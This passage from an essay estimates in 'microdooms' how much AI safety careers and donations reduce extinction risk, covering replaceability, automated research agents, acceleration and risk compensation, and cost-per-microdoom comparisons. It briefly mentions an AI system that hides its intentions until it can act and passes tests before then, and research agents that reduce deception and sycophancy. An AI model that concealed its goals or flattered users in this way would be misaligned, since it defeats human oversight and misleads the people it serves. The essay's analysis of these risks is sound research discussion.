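Data on real researchers show a milder skew than the 2023 model. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* cites a 1989 study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of academics produced about 15% of the output, so they averaged 30% of the overall mean. In the 2023 model, the lower half average 7%. But the Norwegian figures measure how much people publish, and the value of research is probably more uneven than its volume, since most papers get few citations and a few get many. If the average newcomer averts 16 microdooms, someone in the lower half averts about 5 with the Norwegian skew and about 1 with the 2023 one.

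The 2022 author argued that newcomers who don't yet know how good they are should treat themselves as random draws from the field, and so use the average rather than the much lower median. A commenter replied that people can make better guesses than that. Someone who has published research and can get into a leading PhD programme has better prospects than someone with no relevant record.

The commenter is right, and there is another reason not to use the average. Employers hire the candidates who look strongest first, so the person who only just gets a job is probably weaker than a random member of the staff. The skew still makes it worthwhile to try the work for a while, even for someone who expects to be ordinary, because they may turn out to be exceptional and can leave if they don't.

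### Would someone else have done the job?

The models above assume that the newcomer makes the field one person larger. That may not happen when an employer has one vacancy and two good candidates. If the rejected candidate leaves for other work, the effect of taking the job is only the difference in quality between the two. If they instead find another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field does grow by one.

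*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* allows for this by counting 30% of a person's work as a real addition, a figure that the student called a judgement call. This reduces the 9 to 16 microdooms from the updated logarithmic model to about 3 to 5, and leaves about 0.6 for the 2029 graduate with 3.6 years to work. "A few microdooms" is thus a fair guess for a capable person who enters the field soon, if we assume a risk of around 25% and a 5% reduction per doubling, but it is too high for a typical student.

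Junior researchers are the easiest to replace. Many of the fellowships that train them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. These programmes expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, more than the 1,100 people in the September 2025 count. Some fellows will attend more than one programme or leave the field, but many people are clearly competing for the same first jobs. Applications to MATS, one of the largest programmes, have grown by about 80% a year, while the number of people working in safety research has grown by about 25%.

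Senior people are much scarcer. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that employers had become extremely selective. Each experienced researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations look for people who need little supervision and turn away promising candidates even when they have the money to hire them. Someone who can supervise others therefore contributes both their own research and room for more researchers. If a new research manager allows an organisation to hire three people who would otherwise have left the field, the field has four more people, including the manager.

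The same applies to some jobs outside research. Organisations struggle to find experienced heads of operations who also understand AI safety, and their growth can stall without one. This shortage raises the value of anyone who can do the job, but moving into the field is hard. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology called entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made.

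A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show how easy a successful applicant is to replace. If employers reject good candidates because every post is filled, someone else could easily have done the job. If they leave posts empty because nobody meets their standard, a successful applicant fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. An applicant can learn something about which case they are in by asking whether the employer would otherwise have hired the runner-up or kept searching.

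### AI agents that do the research

AI agents now add to the supply of safety researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked as alignment researchers, trying to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

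The effect on the value of one more person depends on how the agents enter the calculation. Suppose they make every human researcher ten times as productive. In the logarithmic model, the field then achieves much more in total, but the next person's effect stays the same, because going from 1,100 people to 1,101 still increases the total work by only one part in 1,100.

Now suppose the agents work independently and add the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. The next person then joins a field of 11,100, and their effect drops from 16 microdooms to 1.6. Humanity is better off in both cases, and the second case is discouraging only for someone deciding whether to do the same work as the agents.

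In a third case, the agents can do some parts of the research and not others. If experiments become easy to run, progress depends on the people who decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that only 200 people can do this well and that the field's achievements grow only with the logarithm of their number. The same formula then puts the effect of adding one more such person at about 87 microdooms.

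The evidence so far fits this third case best. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on failures that researchers had already defined and could measure, so the agents could try a method, see a score and try again. Many of the most worrying problems have no such score. For example, an AI system that hides its intentions until it has the power to act on them may do well on every test before then.

AI models also seem to be poor judges of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). This weakness may not last, given how quickly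 models have improved at other tasks, but there is no sign yet of it going away.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS distinguishes researchers who define new agendas from "Iterators", who develop existing agendas through experiments, and from "Amplifiers", who help research teams grow. Employers have wanted Iterators most, but that is starting to change as organisations grow and coding agents take over more of the engineering. MATS Research also found that automation is raising the standard for human applicants.

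This is bad news for a student who plans to spend three years learning to run experiments, since agents may be doing most of them by then. The prospects are better for people who can already choose research problems, supervise people and agents, or check results that come without a score. Their work has the most influence early, while people are still deciding what the agents will work on.

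## Safety work that speeds up AI or invites more risk

AI safety work could raise the risk from advanced AI, but the estimates for a career in AI safety assume that it either lowers the risk or achieves nothing. Safety researchers sometimes help companies build advanced AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare for it. A company that thinks its AI has become safer may also take chances it would otherwise avoid. If either effect is large enough, a person who takes a safety job adds microdooms instead of averting them.

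### Bringing the date forward

The usual example of safety work that sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed it to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that two of its inventors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were early effective altruists, and that many others who feared AI took key roles at the companies accelerating it.

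Safety research can advance AI in two ways, according to *When is AI safety research harmful*. It helps people get AI systems to do what they want, and it may require new AI abilities, such as a good model of human psychology. The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. Nobody will want the robot until engineers can convey to it what people mean by a clean house, so solving that safety problem is also a step towards selling it.

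In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread, Christiano (2021) gave a reason not to worry much about safety work speeding up AI. He said that even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, and he wasn't trying to. He thought he was a much larger part of the work that would be lacking if AI arrived too soon.

His argument can be put into numbers. The field had 1,100 people by a September 2025 count, so one more average member would do in a year what the whole field does in about eight hours. If that person's work also brings advanced AI forward, the whole field loses that much time to prepare. A year in the job therefore does more good than harm if it brings the date forward by less than about eight hours. The real threshold is somewhat lower, because governments and other institutions lose preparation time too. Glass.ai counted more than 11,000 employees at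 four large AI companies. If they made all the world's progress in AI and contributed equally, each would bring the date forward by about 48 minutes a year. A safety researcher who advanced capabilities as much as one of these employees would still add about ten times as much preparation as the field lost.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, replied in Christiano's thread that safety researchers might advance the field as much as a far larger group would, if they were right about where AI was heading and most other researchers were wrong. She still thought his overall point stood.

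The question came up again in 2026, after Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, urged readers to persuade their smart friends to switch to the field. One commenter objected that the safety community had already caused much of the past decade's progress in AI. The commenter argued that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge share of that progress and that safety researchers are closely involved with both, so helping to found such companies should count as capabilities work.

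Another commenter defended recruitment by comparing shares, as Christiano had. They agreed that Barnes's comment had aged well, but thought safety researchers had been influential because so few other people took AGI seriously. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discussed AGI in 2008, he was a large part of the conversation. Now that many researchers at the leading companies take AGI seriously, the commenter argued, one more person persuaded by a friend should add little. They weren't certain, but said they would need better theoretical arguments or data to change their mind.

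The critic answered that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still produce the ideas that others follow. The critic thought Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its staff took the possibility of self-improving AI more seriously than their rivals did. According to a further comment, anyone who blames the community for the companies should also credit it with decades of public warnings and many of the ideas that people now use to think about the problem.

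Both sides can be right, because the critic is judging the community's whole record and the defender is judging the effect of one more member. Suppose one person's part in founding a company brings advanced AI forward by a year. The field loses a year of work by all 1,100 of its members, far more than an ordinary research career adds. A few such people could make the community's record bad even if nearly everyone else in it did good. But a newcomer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing the same brings advanced AI forward by about nine hours in expectation. The work the field loses in that time is roughly what one member adds in a year, so a newcomer who stays for several years still adds more than the field is expected to lose. The expected loss is much greater for a person with a good chance of founding a leading company or finding an idea that everyone copies.

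Another view is that the safety community changed very little. *The AI people have been right a lot* includes the argument that companies would have done this sort of work anyway, because customers don't want a black box. If so, safety researchers caused little acceleration, but their commercially useful research also did little for safety. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* similarly argues that research is much less worth funding if an AI company might produce it itself within a couple of months. Research with no obvious commercial use looks better because it does less to advance AI and companies are less likely to do it themselves.

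### A model of risk compensation

When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, though many later studies found little or no such effect. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) uses a simple model to show how the same thing could happen with AI.

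In the model, people outside an AI company do some safety work, and the company then decides how capable an AI to deploy. There are four quantities:

- S is the amount of safety work.
- C is how capable the AI is and how widely the company deploys it, counted from the highest level that carries no risk. One unit of C is any increase that is worth one unit of value to the company if people survive.
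- k is how much better the company considers life at C = 0 than an existential catastrophe, which has a value of zero.
- P is the probability of survival, which equals e^(−C/S). It falls as C rises, and it falls more slowly when S is larger.

The company wants the highest expected value V, which is the probability of survival times the value of surviving:

V = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability makes survival more valuable and less likely. The company's best choice is the point where these effects balance and the derivative of V with respect to C is zero:

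e^(−C/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S) = 0, so C = S − k.

If S is smaller than k, the company takes no risk and stays at C = 0. If S is larger, putting C = S − k into the formula for survival gives

P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

When k is zero, the company considers life without advanced AI as bad as a catastrophe. It then chooses C = S, so the probability of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work people do. If they double S, the company doubles C.

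Most people would rather live without advanced AI than die from it, so k is normally positive. Safety work then makes survival less likely, because as S grows, k/S shrinks and P falls from 100% towards 37%. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the company considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

Here are the results for k = 10. The last column adds the assumption that the company gains nothing from going beyond C = 10.

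| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen with no ceiling (C) | Chance of survival with no ceiling | Chance of survival with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 2 | 85% | 85% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 78% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 90% |

When S rises from 12 to 20, the company moves from C = 2 to C = 10, and the chance of survival drops from 85% to 61%. If the company had stayed at C = 2, the chance would have risen to 90%.

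Aeroplanes have followed the pattern in the last column. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led to more deaths by making flying popular. Later ones made each flight much safer, because airlines and pilots had little to gain from being more reckless.

### What the result depends on

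In the table, safety work does harm only while the company is keeping capability below the ceiling for fear of a catastrophe. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* saw no such restraint in 2024 and thought there might never be any. If companies go at full speed whatever safety researchers achieve, safety research can't make them go faster. Trammell mostly agreed about the present, but expected restraint to grow once AI could offer something like utopia at a large risk.

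More recent evidence suggests that the restraint is still weak. *Have we already lost* (2026) notes that even Anthropic has substantially loosened its responsible scaling policy, which ties the development of more capable AI to safety measures. But a company that delays a model because of its dangers is showing some restraint, and research that shortens the delay has a downside as well as a benefit.

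The company also needs time to respond. The risk is lower until it does, so the company may not compensate at all for a safety measure that comes into use shortly before advanced AI arrives. Trammell thinks compensation is usually incomplete, partly because of this lag. But his model has a single company, and he notes that compensation seems to be a bigger worry when several are racing.

The exact results depend on the formula for survival. In a reply to a commenter, Trammell tried P = 1 − C²/S with k at zero, and the chance of survival again stayed the same regardless of the amount of safety work, this time at two-thirds. He also wrote that his results hold for P = S/(C + S), but that is wrong if capability has no ceiling, because once S exceeds k, every increase in C raises V and the company would keep increasing capability without limit.

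In the example, the company gains by its own standards even though the chance of survival falls. When S rises from 12 to 20, V rises from 10.2 to 12.1, because the company values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. Someone who shares the company's values should therefore welcome the safety work, but someone who counts future generations has much more to lose from a catastrophe and probably shouldn't. Another commenter doubted that AI companies and safety researchers want very different things, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. In the model, that disagreement changes how much risk the company takes, but not necessarily whether safety work helps.

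### Mediocre safety work

In the table, the company knows exactly how much safety work people have done. But mediocre work could make AI look safer than it is. If methods work on today's weaker systems, a company, its customers and regulators could conclude that the company can deploy those systems responsibly. The profits would then pay for more capable systems, on which the same methods may fail. Christiano listed two versions of this worry among the ways his own research might turn out to have been harmful. It could give social cover to irresponsible projects, and it could convince people to worry less about alignment.

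Trammell's model can show the difference between real and apparent safety. In this table, k is 10 and S starts at 20, with no ceiling on capability:

| Safety that the work adds | Safety that the company thinks it adds | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 61% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 55% |
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 47% |

The worst case is work that looks useful but adds nothing. It leaves the company worse off even by its own standards, since the true V falls from 12.1 to 11.8. The best case is work that the company doesn't notice, but this is rarely possible because a company usually has to know about a safety method to use it.

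One objection to the mediocre-safety argument is that it seems to condemn all alignment research, since no method removes every danger. Fixing some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe should normally make one less likely. This objection succeeds against anyone who treats incompleteness alone as proof of harm. To show that a particular piece of work is harmful, a critic needs evidence that it will lead people to take more risk and that the extra risk will outweigh the improvement.

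Critics argue that safety teams inside AI companies improve their companies' reputations for safety more than actual safety, and so weaken support for restricting those companies. This is probably more true of a team that only publishes reassuring research than of one that can delay a dangerous release.

Evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities, can correct a company's false confidence. If the company in the last row of the table learned that the work had added nothing, it would go back to C = 10, and the chance of survival would rise from 47% to 61%. The commenter who saw little restraint thought much technical safety research has a similar benefit, because it helps people agree on how large the risk is, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company presses ahead while the others wait.

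Critics of evaluations argue that a test creates false confidence if it misses a dangerous ability, and that finding one may show developers how to get more out of their models. They have made both complaints about METR's work, and the critic in the 2026 exchange thought Barnes underestimated how much METR speeds up AI.

A legal limit on capability would also remove the problem. In the first table, raising S from 20 to 40 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47% if the company can respond freely, but raises it to 78% if the company can't go beyond C = 10. Safety research and limits on AI are therefore worth more together than either is alone, at least in this model. If there is no limit, Trammell suggests concentrating on systems that companies are going to deploy anyway, and being more wary of research that mainly makes them willing to deploy something more powerful.

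### Adjusting for an uncertain sign

Suppose that a job averts 30 microdooms with probability p, and adds 30 otherwise. Its expected effect is

30p − 30(1 − p) = 30(2p − 1) microdooms averted.

If p is the probability that a person's work helps, the expected benefit is 24 when p is 0.9, 6 when p is 0.6, and 0 when p is 0.5. Someone who is 60% sure that their work helps should therefore expect a fifth of the benefit they would expect if they were certain.

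These results assume that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, but there is no particular reason it should be. The next table keeps the benefit at 30 microdooms and varies the harm. Negative numbers mean the job adds risk on average.

| Probability that the job helps | Harm of 10 | Harm of 30 | Harm of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 6 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | −15 |

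The job is worth doing if p is above 0.25 with the smallest harm, above 0.5 with the middle one, and above about 0.67 with the largest. The size of the harm makes little difference when p is 0.9, but when p is 0.6, the job is not worth taking if the harm is the largest of the three.

The value of p should reflect only harms that someone can predict, such as acceleration or risk compensation, rather than the chance that the work will turn out, in hindsight, to have made things worse. Christiano guessed that about half of all well-intentioned actions make things worse, simply because everything has unpredictable consequences. Suppose a job predictably averts 3 microdooms and also has random side effects that are equally likely to avert or add 1,000. It does harm half the time but still averts 3 microdooms on average.

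Christiano also thought that people who make a serious effort to do good should usually worry more about achieving nothing than about doing harm. For instance, a job might have a 50% chance of averting 30 microdooms, a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of adding 30. On average it averts 12, which is 18 fewer than if it were certain to succeed. The chance of achieving nothing accounts for 12 of those 18, and the chance of doing harm accounts for 6.

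Someone choosing between jobs may do better to take one with a smaller effect that is more likely to help. A job that averts 10 microdooms with 95% probability and otherwise adds 10 averts 9 on average, compared with 6 for a job that averts 30 with 60% probability and otherwise adds 30.

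## Giving money to AI safety

Someone who doesn't work in AI safety can still pay other people to do it. How much good the money does depends on what it costs to avert one microdoom. The 2023 blog post that modelled safety careers offered a benchmark, based on what global health charities achieve:

1. Averting one microdoom saves 8,000 people now alive, in expectation.
2. The best charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, save a life for about $5,000.
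3. Saving 8,000 people through those charities would therefore cost 8,000 × $5,000 = $40 million.

If averting a microdoom costs less than $40 million, a donation to AI safety saves more people now alive than an equal donation to global health. The post concluded that safety organisations are probably much cheaper, but it didn't estimate how much they spend to avert a microdoom.

The benchmark needs two corrections, which roughly cancel out. First, a child saved from malaria may still die when advanced AI arrives. If that risk is 25%, only three in four of the children saved will survive, which raises the benchmark to about $53 million. Second, a young child has perhaps 60 years left to live, compared with Bostrom's average of 40 for everyone alive. Counting years of life instead of lives then lowers the benchmark to about $36 million.

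### What a microdoom costs

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that nobody can run a randomised trial on existential risk. All estimates of the cost of averting a microdoom therefore come from models.

Anna Salamon presented an early estimate of how many lives donations to AI safety could save at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she assumed a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion people affected. She estimated that every $100 of funding would save 800 lives, or eight lives per dollar. With 7 billion people alive, a microdoom (a one-in-a-million change in the probability of doom) was worth 7,000 lives, so it cost about $875. At that price, $61 million would have eliminated the entire 7% risk. Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said that the bargain seemed robust.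 She later retracted the claim about robustness and lowered her estimate, though she still thought it was high.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, from 2011, gives an even lower price. It assumes that one randomly chosen researcher will create advanced AI, and that humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously. It also assumes that the risk is 10%, and that 100 good papers on safety, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously. Spending $10 million would then lower the risk by 3 percentage points, at $333 per microdoom. The post calculates that this saves a little over two lives per dollar, but its numbers give 21.

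The post's author doubted the result and looked for an overlooked penalty of at least a thousandfold, but found none. Commenters found several smaller ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that worrying about safety doesn't teach a researcher how to build safe AI. If that researcher gives up, the next one may build the dangerous version anyway, so persuasion mostly delays the danger. Another commenter noted that careless projects move faster, so they are more likely to finish first than they would be in a random draw. Even with the full thousandfold penalty, a microdoom would cost only $333,000.

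The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into the field, which measure the benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One workshop at a machine-learning conference cost $110,000 and produced an estimated 360 of these years, while a $65,000 prize competition produced an estimated 26. In the career model where each doubling of the field's work removes 5% of the remaining risk, one more average year averts about 1.2 microdooms if the risk is 25%. At that rate, the workshop cost about $250 per microdoom averted and the prize about $2,100.

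The workshop figure can't hold as spending grows, because at that rate $5 million would buy more research than the whole field is expected to do. It also leaves out the recruits' salaries. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people whose contributions it needs, and here the people who pay the researchers matter at least as much as the organisers. If a research year costs $200,000, a microdoom costs about $160,000, and the workshop's share of that is negligible. Recruiting is a bargain for a donor only if other funders have salary money that would otherwise go unspent.

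For comparison, astronomers spent roughly $100 million to find out that no asteroid big enough to cause human extinction is about to hit the Earth. If the danger was one in a million per century and the search removed all of it, averting one microdoom cost $100 million.

| What the money buys | Source of the estimate | Dollars per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| A workshop, without later salaries | Center for AI Safety models | 250 |
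| Papers that persuade AI researchers | *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* | 333 |
| Work on AI risk in general | Salamon, 2009 | 875 |
| A prize competition, without later salaries | Center for AI Safety models | 2,100 |
| A researcher's time, if the risk is 25% | Doubling model, $200,000 a year | 160,000 |
| A researcher's time, if the risk is 0.38% | The same | 11 million |
| Global health, for the same number of lives | GiveWell's top charities | 40 million |
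| The search for large asteroids | Rough cost and risk | 100 million |

All the estimates for AI are below the benchmark, including the one that uses the superforecasters' 0.38% risk. They assume that each doubling of the field removes 5% of the remaining risk. With a 25% risk, paying for research still beats global health as long as each doubling removes more than about 0.02%.

### What people would pay

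In 2021 Linch Zhang asked effective altruists how much they would pay to lower existential risk by one basis point (100 microdooms). His own answer was about $100 million, or $1 million per microdoom, and up to three times that for an urgent grant. He leaned against paying $10 million per microdoom.

One respondent guessed that existential risk over the next century would rise from 10% to 10.13% if effective altruists lost $2 billion of their $50 billion, which implies about $1.5 million per microdoom. Another thought that well-directed money could avert a microdoom for $250,000 to $500,000. A third estimated $340,000 to $3.4 million by assuming that grants for the long-term future do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. Because the third estimate assumes that AI safety is better than global health, we can't use it to judge whether that is true.

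Someone in the same discussion also calculated the global health benchmark, assuming a population of 7 billion, and got $35 million per microdoom. Most answers in the discussion were far lower because the movement had limited money. At $40 million per microdoom, $50 billion would avert only 1,250 of them, lowering the probability of doom by an eighth of a percentage point. A donor who can avert a microdoom for $1 million shouldn't pay $40 million, even if averting one is worth that much.

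The economist Charles Jones has asked how much a government should spend. According to Stanford GSB (2026), he starts from the $10 million that US agencies generally use as the value of a statistical life. A country that values lives this highly should pay up to $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. For 340 million Americans, averting one microdoom would then be worth $3.4 billion, without counting anyone abroad. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a summary of Jones's paper, gives his recommended spending as 1–8% of US GDP a year, or at least $290 billion. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.)

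A comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that global health charities can save a life for about 1/2,000 of $10 million, so the same money would do more good there. That is the right comparison for a private donor, and a high value of life doesn't show that AI safety would do more good with the money. But the comparison doesn't work for a budget of Jones's size, because global health charities would run out of cheap ways to save lives long before they had spent it. At $5,000 per life, $290 billion would save 58 million people a year, nearly as many as die worldwide from all causes.

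### Karnofsky's objection

Most of the AI prices in the table are low enough to be suspicious, for reasons Holden Karnofsky gave in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised people who multiply several rough guesses together and act on the result. They admit that the result could be far off, but argue that it is still the best estimate available because it is as likely to be too low as too high.

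Karnofsky compared two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating site that he cites adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. The same method would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70. The imaginary reviews are a prior, meaning what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and they affect the result most when there is little evidence.

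For charities, he proposed treating both the prior and the error in the estimate as normal distributions (bell curves). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. The adjusted estimate is an average of the two, weighted by the inverse of their variances:

adjusted estimate = (m/σ² + X/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, X is the new estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. A rougher estimate has a larger τ, so X gets less weight.

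Suppose that someone estimates the cost of a microdoom at $40,000, which is 1,000 times better than the global health benchmark. Estimates like this go wrong by factors, so it makes sense to apply the formula to logarithms. With logarithms to base 10, the benchmark is 0 and the estimate is 3. Let the prior be centred on the benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of the ways to spend money are between a third as good and three times as good. Let the error have a standard deviation of 1, or a factor of ten. Then

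adjusted estimate = (0/0.25 + 3/1) / (1/0.25 + 1/1) = 3/5 = 0.6.

Since 10^0.6 is about 4, the donation falls from 1,000 times as good as the benchmark to about four times as good, and the price of a microdoom rises from $40,000 to about $10 million.

This adjustment lowers the estimate much more than the discounts people usually apply. Someone who assumes a 90% chance that the estimate is worthless would still count the donation as 100 times as good as the benchmark. Karnofsky argued that such discounts look cautious but don't depend on how rough the estimate is or how far it is from the prior.

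The most extreme case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. If the number is large enough, paying has the higher value in a naive calculation, however unlikely the threat. Karnofsky used a prior with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assumed that the error in a claim of size X is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). That is 0.5 for a claim of 1 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so the more extreme claim counts for less.

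Past estimates of the cost of saving a life give reason for some scepticism. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer wrote that $200 could save a life, and GiveWell expected one of its recommended charities to save lives for under $1,000 each. The figure is now about $5,000. The earlier estimates were too low by a factor of 5 to 25, even though researchers in that field can run trials and count deaths, whereas nobody has ever counted averted microdooms.

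### Which prior fits

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in a comment that estimates need this kind of adjustment. He compared it to IQ tests, where someone who scores 150 will probably score lower the second time. But he argued that Karnofsky had refuted only a bad way of calculating expected value, not the idea of choosing the option with the highest expected value. He also doubted that normal or lognormal curves fit cases like Pascal's mugging.

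The shape of the prior strongly affects the estimate. A normal prior treats a result ten standard deviations above average as about 10^22 times less likely than an average one, which almost rules it out before anyone examines the evidence. Critics pointed out that such a prior would also have ruled out events that did happen. If the prior is instead normal on a logarithmic scale, high values are less improbable, and a few very good possibilities pull the average above the midpoint. In the example, the midpoint is four times the benchmark, but the average, which determines expected lives saved, is nearly seven times the benchmark.

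The assumed spread of the prior matters even more. The next table keeps the estimate at 1,000 times the benchmark, with an error of a factor of ten:

| One standard deviation of the prior | Midpoint after adjustment | Average after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.8 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| A factor of 3.2 | 4 times | 7 times |
| A factor of 10 | 32 times | 120 times |
| A factor of 32 | 120 times | 750 times |

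Anyone who believes that the best uses of money are hundreds of times better than typical ones therefore needs to adjust very little.

Critics also questioned whether ordinary charities are the right comparison, since most aren't trying to do the most good per dollar. One commenter imagined a million computer programs, of which only three were written to score well on a test. A randomly chosen program has a one-in-a-million chance of being the best, but the best is probably one of the three. Similarly, the ineffectiveness of a million local charities is weak evidence about a group set up to reduce the largest risk it can find.

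Karnofsky could answer that if microdooms could really be averted so cheaply, someone would already have paid to avert them. This argument is good in a field with many donors, but weaker for AI safety, which had very few donors in 2011 and mainly benefits people who can't pay for it. Discounting a careful estimate on these grounds could also count the same doubt twice, since the estimate may already include its author's scepticism.

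In a later exchange, Karnofsky agreed that his argument doesn't rule out giving to charities that reduce existential risk. He aimed it at charities with little to recommend them beyond enormous stakes. His argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to the comparison with global health used here, which counts only people now alive and doesn't rely on a tiny chance of a vast future. But the comparison also depends on the share of risk that research removes, which nobody has measured, and any figure for it is the kind of rough guess he warned about.

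The asteroid search may be a better starting point than ordinary charities, because it actually reduced an existential risk. Suppose the prior is centred on the search's $100 million per microdoom, and both the prior and the $160,000 estimate for research have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Combining them gives a midpoint of $4 million per microdoom and an average of about $1 million. This prior is probably too pessimistic for anyone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than asteroids, because there would be more risk to reduce.

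The calculation still assumes that the work does no harm. If a donor is only 60% sure that it helps, and thinks the possible harm is as large as the benefit, the price of averting one microdoom rises fivefold to about $5 million. A $5,000 donation would then avert a thousandth of a microdoom and save eight people in expectation, compared with one through global health. It would lower the donor's own risk of death by at most a thousandth of a micromort, about the ordinary risk a 30-year-old faces in 25 seconds.

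### The next dollar

Longterm Wiki puts funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. Jones's lowest figure for the United States alone is more than 2,000 times as large. The small budget suggests that donors haven't exhausted the best opportunities, though it doesn't prove that the next dollar will do much good.

In the doubling model, the price of a microdoom rises slightly faster than the total amount of work. The field's expected total of 15,000 researcher-years would cost $3 billion at $200,000 each. If the field did ten times as much work, the unadjusted price would rise from $160,000 to about $1.9 million. It would reach the global health benchmark only after total spending of about $500 billion, or about $10 billion using the superforecasters' 0.38% risk.

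These figures are based on the assumption that research grows in proportion to funding, but a shortage of supervisors limits how many people employers can hire. If only one extra dollar in five leads to additional research, that research costs five times as much. Donations are therefore likely to achieve more by paying for experienced people or training new supervisors than by creating junior posts. Longterm Wiki puts the cost of moving one person into the field through a training programme at $5,000 to $40,000, again excluding their salary.

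The effect of a small donation also depends on what large funders would do. If a large funder would have covered a group's budget anyway, the donation frees that funder's money for something else, and the donor has in effect paid for the funder's least promising grant. A donation adds more when it goes to a group that large funders can't support or haven't noticed.

Donors have little public research to help them find such groups. According to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, large funders gain little from publishing their analyses, and critics in a small field risk offending people they know. In April 2026 a member of the funding platform Manifund mentioned one published cost-effectiveness analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and said Manifund had no others on the way.

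## Speeding up advanced AI

A selfish person who may not live long enough to benefit from advanced AI has a reason to want it sooner. A late 2023 LessWrong post argues for this openly. Its author wants AGI to arrive as late as possible while still saving them and the people close to them.

The author had never met anyone who said this, but suspected that some people hold the view secretly because others would call them sociopathic. They thought it fits how most people live, valuing their own lives and their families' far above those of strangers or distant descendants. The view also calls for some caution, because nobody would be saved if AGI killed everyone. But the author feared that governments, which are better at delaying things than at speeding them up, would entrench a pause so deeply that it lasted beyond the author's lifetime. They cited nuclear power and human genetic enhancement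 as technologies that society had held back this way.

*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* considers a hypothetical choice between AGI today with a 50% risk of extinction and AGI in 70 years with a 1% risk. A 55-year-old would have to live to 125 to see the safer version. Waiting therefore gives them perhaps 15 to 50 more years of ordinary life, while AGI today gives them a 50% chance of living for thousands of years. The post says a selfish person might reasonably choose AGI today, but calls that choice abhorrent from an altruistic perspective because it risks all future generations for the benefit of a relatively small group.

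Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for life after rejuvenation makes the gamble look even better. Someone who expects to live 30 more years without AGI, and wants as many years as possible on average, should accept any risk up to about 98%, though few people would. If the person values each year 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth only about 1.6 times as much as 30, and they should refuse any risk above 39%, including the coin flip. With a 1% annual discount, the limit is 72%. The selfish case for haste therefore depends heavily on how much someone cares today about centuries they might live to see.

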